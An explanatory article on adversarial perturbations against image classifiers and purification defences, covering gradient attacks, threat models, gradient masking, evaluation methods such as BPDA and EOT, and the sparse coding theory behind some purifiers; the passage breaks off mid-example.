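# Removing adversarial perturbations from inputs with sparse coding and autoencoders

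## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of cleaning an input before classification

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the numbers making up an image and returns a label such as "dog" or "ship". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Some defences pass every input through a separate function, called a purifier, to try to remove any perturbation before the classifier receives the image. Many purifiers encode the image in a simpler form and rebuild it from the encoding.

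The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel value up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's input scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looked identical to the original, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

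Goodfellow and colleagues explain this vulnerability mostly as the combined effect of many small changes. If a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, an attacker can add a small amount $\epsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtract $\epsilon$ from every input with a negative one. This raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Each input changes by only $\epsilon$, but the total effect grows with $n$, and an image has thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions tend to cancel, so training with it gives little protection against an attack. A network they trained on handwritten digits with random noise added still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

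### Budgets and gradient attacks

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. Experiments therefore set a budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm. Most of the figures below concern CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, which image files store as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step of brightness in one colour. The table gives the budgets that *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) used for a perturbation $e$ with entries $e_i$.

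| Norm | Size of the perturbation | Budget | What the budget allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | the largest $\lvert e_i \rvert$ | 8/255 | all 3,072 values move by up to 8 steps |
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}$ | 1 | one value crosses its whole range, or all of them move by 4 to 5 steps |
| $\ell_1$ | $\sum_i \lvert e_i \rvert$ | 12 | twelve values cross their whole range, or all of them move by about 1 step |

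The $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 is the most common. It amounts to about 3% of the brightness range, applied anywhere and everywhere.

To find a damaging perturbation within the budget, most attacks follow a gradient. Training a network already involves a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong, and a routine for working out how the loss responds to each weight. The same routine shows how the loss responds to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that information once:

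$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is the image and $y$ is its correct label. The sign for each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method is designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

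Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget around the original image whenever a step has left it. With a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image, PGD is just FGSM. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. That holds only if the gradient is informative, and some defences spoil the gradient without making wrong answers any harder to cause.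 The name for this is gradient masking.

Researchers measure a defended system by its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered inputs, and its robust accuracy, the share on inputs attacked within a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack used. A weak attack misses perturbations that a better one would find, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. To make figures comparable, the public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says AutoAttack is still the standard test. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists an ordinary network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at a budget of 8/255.

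### What the attacker knows

The American standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including any defence. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, though they may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. A black-box attacker has no access to the target's gradients, but can compute a perturbation on another model and try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it often works.

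For purifiers, the most important of these in-between cases is the classifier-only attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but does not know about the purifier, or ignores it. Papers on purification often report accuracy under this attack, which can be very misleading. Hoang and colleagues tested one setting of their own purifier on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 91.18%, and a classifier-only attack with 20 PGD steps reduced it only to 87.88%. When the attacker also knew the purifier, and used the same budget and number of steps, accuracy was 48.17%, about 40 points lower than under the classifier-only attack.

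### Adversarial training, the usual comparison

The standard defence has no purifier. Adversarial training attacks the training images as training goes along and teaches the network the right labels for the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a minimum over a maximum,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|e\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+e), y)\Big],$$

in which the inner part looks for the worst perturbation of each image and the outer part adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to withstand it. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, got to 74%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through the 98 robust models that RobustBench lists for this setting, and the best of them has 75.28% robust and 93.6%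 clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% clean. So on tiny pictures in ten classes, the strongest listed model still gets one attacked image in four wrong, and it pays about six points of clean accuracy for the privilege. These are the numbers a purifier has to be measured against.

### A purifier and its two requirements

A purifier is a function $T$ applied to every input, attacked or not, since the system has no way of knowing which inputs an attacker has touched. The classifier $f$ then works on the result, and the whole system outputs $f(T(x))$. For this to help, $T$ has to satisfy two requirements:

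1. $T(x)$ must keep what the classifier needs, so that $f(T(x))$ is still right on unaltered images.
2. $T(x+e)$ must be close to $T(x)$ for every perturbation $e$ within the budget.

Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A $T$ that returns its input unchanged meets the first perfectly but does nothing for the second, while one that turns every image into the same grey square meets the second perfectly but leaves the classifier guessing. Meeting both is hard because, in practice, improving one tends to worsen the other. When Hoang and colleagues let their purifier move images 50% farther, accuracy against an attacker who knew the purifier rose from 48.17% to 69.08%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.18% to 85.68%.

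Papers often state a more ambitious goal, that $T(x+e)$ should be close to the original image $x$. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, note that this problem has no unique solution, because two different clean images can be perturbed into the same attacked image. They aim instead for a purified image that the classifier labels correctly. The two requirements above are also weaker than recovering $x$. They allow $T$ to alter a clean image visibly, provided the classifier still labels it correctly and the attacked copy comes out nearly the same. They also seem closer to what purifiers do. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines several purifiers and finds that, given perturbed inputs, they rarely restore the original and more often smooth the perturbation into a weaker, more uniform one.

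Purification can leave behind a small perturbation, $T(x+e) - T(x)$, and how small it must be depends on how sensitive the classifier is to such changes. A purifier that shrinks every change of 8 steps to 2 steps could still fail, since GoogLeNet mistook a panda for a gibbon after changes of a single step. The second requirement also covers every $e$ in the budget, including the one that an attacker picks because $T$ handles it badly, so good average behaviour on noisy images is weak evidence that a purifier meets it.

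### The assumption about natural images

Researchers usually expect such a $T$ to exist because natural images seem to occupy only a small part of the space of all possible images. An image made of 3,072 random numbers looks like television static and almost never like a horse. Photographs of horses differ in comparatively few ways, such as pose, light and background, so natural images might lie on a thin, curved, low-dimensional set called a manifold, like a bent sheet of paper in a room. If an adversarial perturbation mostly pushes an image off this manifold, a purifier can undo most of the damage by moving the image to the nearest point on it.

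Hoang and colleagues make clear that this is an assumption of the methods they describe. It contains two claims: that natural images lie near such a set, and that perturbations point mainly away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues offer some support for the second. They moved a handwritten digit step by step along the direction of an attack and observed the network's output. The network classified the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image, and incorrectly over wide stretches beyond it.

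Other evidence suggests that some perturbations move an image along the sheet of natural images towards another class. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from this small test that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images. One image of a horse no longer looked like a horse, even though the perturbation stayed within a budget of 8/255. Moving such an image to the nearest natural image would not restore its original class. The network was a robust one, which is harder to fool, so attacks on ordinary classifiers may seldom change an image this much. But an attacker who knows that a purifier will remove any change that takes an image off the sheet has good reason to look for changes along it.

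The set of natural images that a purifier learns from examples also differs from the true set, if there is one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that learns to model the images themselves as well as their labels. It misclassified 0.88% of clean digits and 97.5% of attacked ones, at the large budget of 0.25 per pixel, so modelling the data was not enough to resist the attack. By October 2016, Goodfellow (2016) had listed "removing perturbation with an autoencoder" among failed defences in lecture slides. Autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, remain one of the main tools for purification.

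### Why purifiers remain attractive

Purification is appealing largely because a purifier can learn from images alone, without labels or attacks. Adversarial training needs both, and generating the attacks takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step at nine times the usual amount when each image undergoes a ten-step attack, and they trained their 74% model on 300 million synthetic images.

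A purifier trained without attacks is also not tied to one norm. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025), an adversarially trained network scored 70.72% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the kind it was trained on, but only 28.98% against $\ell_2$ attacks and 8.48% against $\ell_1$ attacks. DiffPure, a purifier that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a generative model, scored much lower against $\ell_\infty$ attacks (42.2%) but much higher against $\ell_2$ (60.8%) and $\ell_1$ (44.3%) attacks.

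Finally, a purifier can be placed in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. Some methods keep only part of this convenience. Hoang and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier on purified images as well as ordinary ones. Purification also shifts computation from training to use, since every image has to pass through $T$. Huang and colleagues present about 0.2 seconds per image as a marked improvement for their kind of purifier.

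Methods that encode the image follow one of two designs. Reconstruct-then-classify methods rebuild the image from its encoding and classify the rebuilt image. The encoding may be an autoencoder's compressed representation or a sparse code, which is a list of weights, mostly zero, on small stock patterns. Classify-from-code methods classify the sparse code directly.

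## How purifying defences are tested

Papers on both designs report robust accuracies, which depend heavily on how the attacker accounted for the purifier $T$, if at all. A classifier-only attack ignores $T$ and follows the gradient of $L(f(x), y)$, although the full system computes $f(T(x))$. It produces a perturbation that the classifier $f$ handles badly, but $T$ may well remove it because the attack didn't select for changes that survive $T$.

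*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares two attacks on an ordinary image classifier placed behind each of eight purifiers: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers, a family that includes DiffPure. The first attack targeted only the classifier. At a budget of 4/255, it fooled the bare classifier every time, but the purified systems only 5.0% to 32.8% of the time. The second attack was computed through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion method called DDIM, and the resulting images fooled the eight purified systems 58.0% to 96.2% of the time. The attacker needed only a similar purifier, without access to any of the eight being tested.

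Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. An adaptive attack is one built for a particular finished defence, using knowledge of how it works.

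*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classifier-only result still has some use as a check on the adaptive one. The adaptive attack should do much better, and if it doesn't, it probably has a fault. One defence the paper examines blends each input with other images before classification. Its inventors reported 63.4% accuracy against attackers unaware of the defence and roughly 57% against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, about the same as the classifier's accuracy with no defence (42.5%).

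### Gradient masking

An adaptive attack on a purifier needs the gradient of the whole system. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_x L(f(T(x)), y) = J_T(x)^\top \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z=T(x)}$$

where $J_T(x)$, the Jacobian of the purifier, records how strongly each output value of $T$ responds to each input value. Purifiers often spoil this factor, which masks the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced this kind of gradient masking to three sources, and purifiers can have all of them.

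Some purifiers contain steps without a useful derivative. For example, if a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, nearly all small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the output jumps at the points where the rounding changes. JPEG compression also involves rounding, as do some sparse coding methods. The defence in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2021) keeps only the largest weights in the code and reduces each one to little more than its sign.

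Randomness can also make the gradients used in an attack misleading. If the purifier adds fresh noise to each input, the attacker computes a gradient with one draw of the noise, but the purifier uses a different draw on the attacked image.

Many purifiers run a long iterative computation, and their Jacobian is a product with one factor per step. If each step shrinks the gradient by 10%, about 0.00003 of it is left after 100 steps, while 10% growth per step enlarges it almost 14,000-fold. Standard backpropagation also stores every intermediate result, so it can run out of memory.

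*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) attributes the obscured gradients of diffusion purifiers to the combination of randomness and repeated calls to the denoising network. RobustBench avoids the difficulty of testing such defences by excluding models that have zero gradients, use randomness or optimise while classifying, as *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) explains. Many purifiers are therefore excluded, and the evidence for them comes from tests that their inventors designed.

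### How evaluators compensate

For steps without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The evaluator runs the real purifier on the way forward, but on the way back uses the derivative of some smooth function that behaves similarly. A purifier is supposed to return something close to its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. $J_T$ then drops out of the equation:

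$$\nabla_x L(f(T(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z=T(x)}$$

An attack on the classifier alone would compute the classifier's gradient at $x$. Computing it at the purified input $T(x)$ instead makes the search account for the perturbation that remains after purification.

BPDA tests a purifier against an attacker who can see its output but knows only roughly how that output responds to changes in the input. The attack runs the real purifier forward but computes gradients through a differentiable substitute, so it is too weak if the substitute is a poor match. Croce and colleagues add that the identity function can be a weak substitute for purifiers that run many iterations. A better substitute sometimes lowers the measured accuracy sharply. One defence encoded each pixel value as a row of binary values, and its inventors' own attack left it with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye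 and colleagues used a smooth version of the encoding on the backward pass and reduced the accuracy to 0% with the same perturbation budget.

For randomness, evaluators use expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(T_r(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(T_{r_i}(x)), y)$$

Here $T_r$ is the purifier with random draw $r$. The attacker knows how the purifier generates its random numbers but not the draw itself, and looks for a perturbation that works on average over the possible draws. A defence that randomly resizes and pads images kept 32.8% accuracy under its inventors' own strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%.

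Tramèr and colleagues found a similar gap for ME-Net, a purifier that deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Accuracy was 35% under BPDA alone and 15% when they also averaged the gradient over 40 random draws. ME-Net's original evaluation restarted the attack from several points to account for the randomness, which doesn't help much when every step follows a noisy gradient.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is too weak if it uses too few draws, but more draws can make the attack slow. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, the attack's success rate against the diffusion purifier DiffPure was 49.0% with one draw, 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten, but going from five to ten draws raised the attack time from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes per image.

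The final score also depends on the number of draws. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) scored a diffusion purifier on single draws and then on its average prediction over 50 draws. Clean accuracy rose from 89.00% to 93.33%. Robust accuracy fell by three points under one attack and rose by six under another, so single draws can overstate or understate it.

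Hoang and colleagues argue for a stricter test in which the attacker also knows the random numbers, which makes the purifier effectively deterministic and EOT unnecessary. They cite experiments in which random purifiers lost most of their robust accuracy under this test, though they concede that the setting may be less practical. Carlini and colleagues consider it legitimate for a defence to keep fresh random numbers secret. They fix the numbers only for debugging, since an attack that fails even against fixed randomness is probably faulty. The stricter test seems most useful for showing how much of a purifier's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers.

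Du and colleagues handle long computations more directly, by storing the intermediate images outside the gradient computation and recomputing each step during the backward pass. This takes more time but gives exact gradients without running out of memory. Measured robustness can be much lower with exact gradients. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy using approximate gradients, while Du and colleagues measured 42.75% using exact ones.

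Evaluators can also mask a gradient by accident. *TARO* (2026) describes this happening with CLIPure, a purifier that optimises each image before classification. If the test ignores how those optimisation steps depend on the input, the attack receives an incomplete gradient. *TARO* reports that one version of CLIPure fell from 91.1% to 0.0% when the attack used the complete gradient.

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a source model, so it doesn't need the purifier's gradients. The source model should be as similar as possible to the defended one. If the attack works, the defended model is vulnerable even if its own gradients don't reveal it. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the two models may be sensitive to different changes. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks computed through a filter that averages neighbouring pixels always succeeded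 against that filter but fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time.

Transfer tests can also overstate robustness when many of the transferred images are unperturbed. Croce and colleagues re-examined a defence called SODEF, which had been tested on transferred images generated with AutoAttack. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it cannot fool the source model. The source model was a robust classifier, so most of the supposedly attacked images were clean. SODEF scored 60.9% on this set. On images perturbed to maximise the source model's loss, it scored 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the classifier without SODEF.

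### What re-testing found

Athalye and colleagues tried their techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine had argued that their defences resisted white-box attacks, but had given no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these, and to 55% for the seventh, which was tested on handwritten digits. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up. Combining adversarial training with the on-off-switch defence, or with a purifier called PixelDefend, was no more robust than adversarial training alone.

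Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had such an evaluation, and bypassed every one. Most turned out to be no more robust than a comparable undefended model. The attacks needed no new techniques. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

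Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. They argue that someone can build a fragile defence that stops any given attack, so surviving a long list of attacks isn't strong evidence by itself. They also warn that their results don't prove the underlying ideas worthless. When they removed ME-Net's purifier and attacked only the classifier, they couldn't get accuracy below 10%, although the classifier had been trained on masked and rebuilt images, without any attacks. The retrained classifier may therefore account for much of the 15% accuracy that remained under their best attack on the full system.

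Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that do extra computation on each input, seven of which alter the input itself. They found that the reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine. Four weakened an already robust classifier. All nine defences took longer to run than the classifier alone, by a factor of 2 to 518.

### What purifiers do to a perturbation

These re-tests measure how often the final label is wrong, which leaves open what happens to the perturbation inside the purifier. The researchers behind *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, looked at the purified images directly. They took 100 images and added random noise that moved every colour value up or down by 16/255, with five noise patterns per image. They compared each purified result with the purified version of the unaltered image, averaging over ten runs where the purifier was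 random. Each colour value in the output then received one of three labels:

- "purified" if it moved by no more than 2/255 under all five patterns
- "smooth" if it moved farther than that every time and always in the same direction, although the noise at that spot had gone both up and down
- "sensitive" in all other cases, where the output still depended on the noise or was unstable

Relatively few values were purified and many were smooth, which is the basis for the finding that purifiers seldom restore the original input. Smooth values are of little use to an attacker because reversing the noise does not reverse the response, so an attack has to rely on the sensitive values. Every pair of purifiers shared some sensitive values, which may be why attacks computed through DDIM worked on the other eight purifiers.

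The experiment used random noise at four times the budget of the study's main attacks. Because the noise was random, the results describe typical behaviour and could miss a worst case. The experiment also compared $T(x+e)$ with $T(x)$, not with $x$, so it shows only that purifiers often fail the second requirement, which is to produce the same output for a perturbed image as for the clean one. It doesn't test whether $T(x)$ resembles $x$, which is important for BPDA.

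The identity approximation assumes that $T(x)$ is close to $x$. The study's maps for a clean image show that this is roughly true of filters and JPEG compression, but that diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes. The table gives success rates for two attacks that the researchers computed through DDIM and then tried on each purifier. Both attacks used EOT with five draws and a budget of 4/255, but one used the identity in the backward pass and the other used DDIM's actual derivative.

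| Purifier | Type | Success with the identity | Success with the actual derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | filter | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian | noise and filter | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | compression | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| SSNI | diffusion | 64.0% | 91.2% |
| MimicDiffusion | diffusion | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| DCDefense | diffusion | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| DiffPure | diffusion | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | diffusion | 15.8% | 58.0% |

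Using the identity weakens the attack by 14 to 17 points against the two filters and by 48 against DiffPure, so someone who had tested DiffPure only in this way would have thought it very robust. The division isn't perfect, since the identity did better against SSNI than against JPEG. SSNI also had the highest clean accuracy of the eight, so perhaps it changes images less than other diffusion purifiers do. These are all transfer results, and running BPDA on each purifier directly could give different numbers. Still, the explanation fits the pattern, and it suggests checking how much any purifier changes a clean image before trusting its BPDA figure.

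### Checking a robustness figure

A reader can check much of an evaluation without running code. The most important check is whether the attack had full knowledge of the purifier, meaning it used the purifier's gradient or a sensible approximation and averaged over any randomness. Some papers use "gray-box" for results from attacks that target only the classifier. It also helps to check the classifier's robust accuracy without the purifier, because a defence that uses an adversarially trained classifier can score well even if the purifier contributes nothing.

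Accuracy under attack should fall to zero, or at least to the level of guessing, as the perturbation budget grows. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no defence can do better than chance. All eight purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* failed on every image at 16/255, far below that limit. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on images of web-shop pages, two purifiers still had accuracies of 30% and 35% on ten pages at 128/255, just over half the range. Unless guessing would do as well, the attack missed perturbations that must exist. Running it for longer at the ordinary budget, with one extra restart, lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and the other's by 15, so the original attack had overestimated accuracy at that budget for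 at least the latter purifier.

The attacks should also differ in kind. A second version of PGD adds little to the first, and the single-step FGSM is inadequate as the only test. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if it survives every attack. Even well-known attacks can be too weak. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and uses PGD with EOT as the stronger test. In a fuller evaluation, Bakiskan and colleagues tried several substitutes for the missing derivatives, confirmed that large perturbation budgets reduced accuracy to zero, and added transfer attacks and attacks that use only the system's outputs. The number of random restarts mattered most, and increasing it from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy by about ten points in some settings.

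Attacks that use gradients should outperform attacks that don't on nearly every image, because they have more information. If a transfer attack or a random search succeeds where PGD fails, the gradient is probably masked. For example, in the paper that introduced the on-off-switch defence, the version with adversarial training scored 80% against a white-box attack but only 67% against images transferred from another model. This comparison is less useful for randomised purifiers, because existing gradient-free attacks also do badly against randomness. ME-Net withstood two such attacks in the paper that introduced it, but BPDA with EOT reduced its accuracy to 15%.

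## Why a sparse code leaves out part of a perturbation

A few well-chosen patterns are enough to rebuild a natural image almost exactly, but rebuilding an arbitrary change to its pixels usually takes many. Purifiers that reconstruct an image before classifying it often rely on this old observation from signal processing. A purifier that describes each image with only a few patterns should therefore leave out most of a perturbation. How much it leaves out depends on the patterns and on whether the attacker knows them.

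### The sparse coding objective

The patterns behind a sparse code, such as edges or blobs, are called atoms, and they form the columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary. The code $a$ holds one weight per atom, and the weighted sum $Da$ should come close to the image $x$. The usual way to find such a code is to solve

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The first term is the squared difference between the image and its rebuilt version. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by $\lambda$, so an atom gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the first term by more than it adds to the second. When $\lambda = 0$, the code reproduces everything it can, including any perturbation. A very large $\lambda$ makes every weight zero, so the code reproduces none of the image.

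Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values makes the code easier to compute than limiting the number of non-zero weights. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains that finding the best code with a given number of atoms is NP-hard for general dictionaries, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The sum of absolute values makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. It still produces exact zeros, because even a tiny weight adds $\lambda$ times its size to the penalty. A squared penalty would add almost nothing for tiny weights, so it would shrink all the weights without removing any.

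There is a simple exact solution when the atoms are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and no two overlap. The projection $\beta_i = d_i^\top x$ measures how much of atom $d_i$ the image contains, and the best weight is

$$a_i = \mathrm{sign}(\beta_i)\max(|\beta_i| - \lambda,\, 0)$$

This operation, soft thresholding, sets projections smaller than $\lambda$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\lambda$. Hard thresholding also removes the small ones but leaves the rest unchanged. With the threshold set at the $K$-th largest projection, it gives the best code that uses $K$ atoms.

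Many dictionaries are overcomplete, meaning they have more atoms than the image has pixel values. A larger choice of atoms allows shorter codes, but some atoms then have to overlap, and quite different codes can produce nearly the same picture.

### Learning the dictionary

Early dictionaries were fixed sets of patterns, such as wavelets, which are shifted and stretched copies of a short wave. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from patches of natural images instead. The objective is the same, but the minimisation now runs over $D$ as well as over the codes of all the training images. It is convex in either one with the other held fixed, but not in both together, so most methods alternate:

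1. Hold the dictionary fixed and compute a sparse code for each training image.
2. Hold the codes fixed and adjust the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error.
3. Repeat until the error stops falling.

The atoms must also keep a fixed length, or the method could reduce the penalty just by enlarging the atoms and shrinking the weights. Methods differ mainly in the second step. In *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2*, Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke (2026) take gradient steps on the atoms. *Astronomical Image Denoising Using Dictionary Learning* (2013) describes two older options, MOD and K-SVD. MOD updates the whole dictionary at once, while K-SVD goes through the atoms one by one and fits each to the patches that use it.

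Researchers used sparse codes to remove ordinary noise before they used them against attacks. Elad and Aharon (2006), cited by Mairal and colleagues among the early applications, removed noise from photographs with learned dictionaries. Random noise adds a little to the projection onto every atom in an orthonormal set, while the image is concentrated in a few large projections. A threshold between the two sizes removes most of the noise and keeps most of the image. An attacker, however, can choose which atoms the perturbation falls on, so it may not be spread thinly like random noise.

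### Computing a code

When atoms overlap, no simple formula gives the code, so programs use iterative methods. Greedy pursuit builds the code one atom at a time. In its most common form, orthogonal matching pursuit, the program finds the atom most aligned with the part of the image that remains, refits the weights of all the atoms chosen so far, and subtracts their weighted sum from the original image. It stops after a set number of atoms or when the remainder is small enough. Choosing an atom is a discrete step, which is one way a purifier can mask its gradient.

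Iterated soft thresholding starts from a rough code and repeats

$$a \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(a + \eta D^\top (x - Da)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $S_{\eta\lambda}$ is soft thresholding at $\eta\lambda$. The part inside the brackets moves the weights in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error, and the thresholding then applies the penalty. LISTA, a learned version, is a neural network that runs a fixed number of such steps with trained matrices.

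The Locally Competitive Algorithm (LCA) borrows its form from models of neurons. Each atom has an internal state $u_i$, and the states change over time according to

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = D^\top x - u - (D^\top D - I)\,a, \qquad a = S_\lambda(u)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, explain the parts. The drive $D^\top x$ raises the state of every atom that matches the image. The leak $-u$ pulls each state back towards zero. The third term is inhibition: $D^\top D$ records how much each pair of atoms overlaps, so an active atom pushes down the states of similar ones, and subtracting the identity matrix $I$ stops it from inhibiting itself. The threshold then sets the weight to zero wherever the state is small. (Dibbo and colleagues allow only positive weights, while the version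 here allows both signs.)

Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.9, the image is exactly the first atom, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The drives are 1 and 0.9, so thresholding alone would switch on both atoms. Under LCA, the first atom settles at a weight of 0.9 and inhibits the second by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The second atom's state falls to 0.09, just below the threshold, so its weight is zero. The resulting code uses only the first atom and minimizes the sparse coding objective.

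LCA is slow on ordinary computers. *WARP-LCA* (Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) reports that LCA typically takes hundreds of iterations per input, and that with the $\ell_1$ penalty its step-by-step form is equivalent to iterated soft thresholding. A hard threshold gives sparser codes but makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm can settle on a poor solution.

### How far an attacker can move one projection

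Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $e$ with no entry larger than $\epsilon$. The projection on an atom $d$ then changes by

$$|d^\top(x+e) - d^\top x| = \Big|\sum_i d_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_i |d_i||e_i| \le \epsilon\|d\|_1$$

The attacker reaches this limit by setting $e = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(d)$, the same method Goodfellow and colleagues used on a weighted sum inside a classifier.

The limit depends on how widely the atom spreads. An atom of length 1 that covers an 8-by-8 patch evenly has 64 entries of magnitude 1/8, so $\|d\|_1 = 8$. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move its projection by up to 64/255, or about 0.25. A single-pixel atom has $\|d\|_1 = 1$, so its projection can move by only about 0.03. Random noise that shifts each pixel up or down by 8/255 typically moves either projection by about 0.03, because most of the contributions cancel on the larger atom. A threshold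 tuned to remove noise can therefore be several times too low to stop an attack.

A case with four pixels and two atoms shows what thresholding does to a perturbation. Take

$$d_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,1,1,1), \qquad d_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1,-1,1,-1)$$

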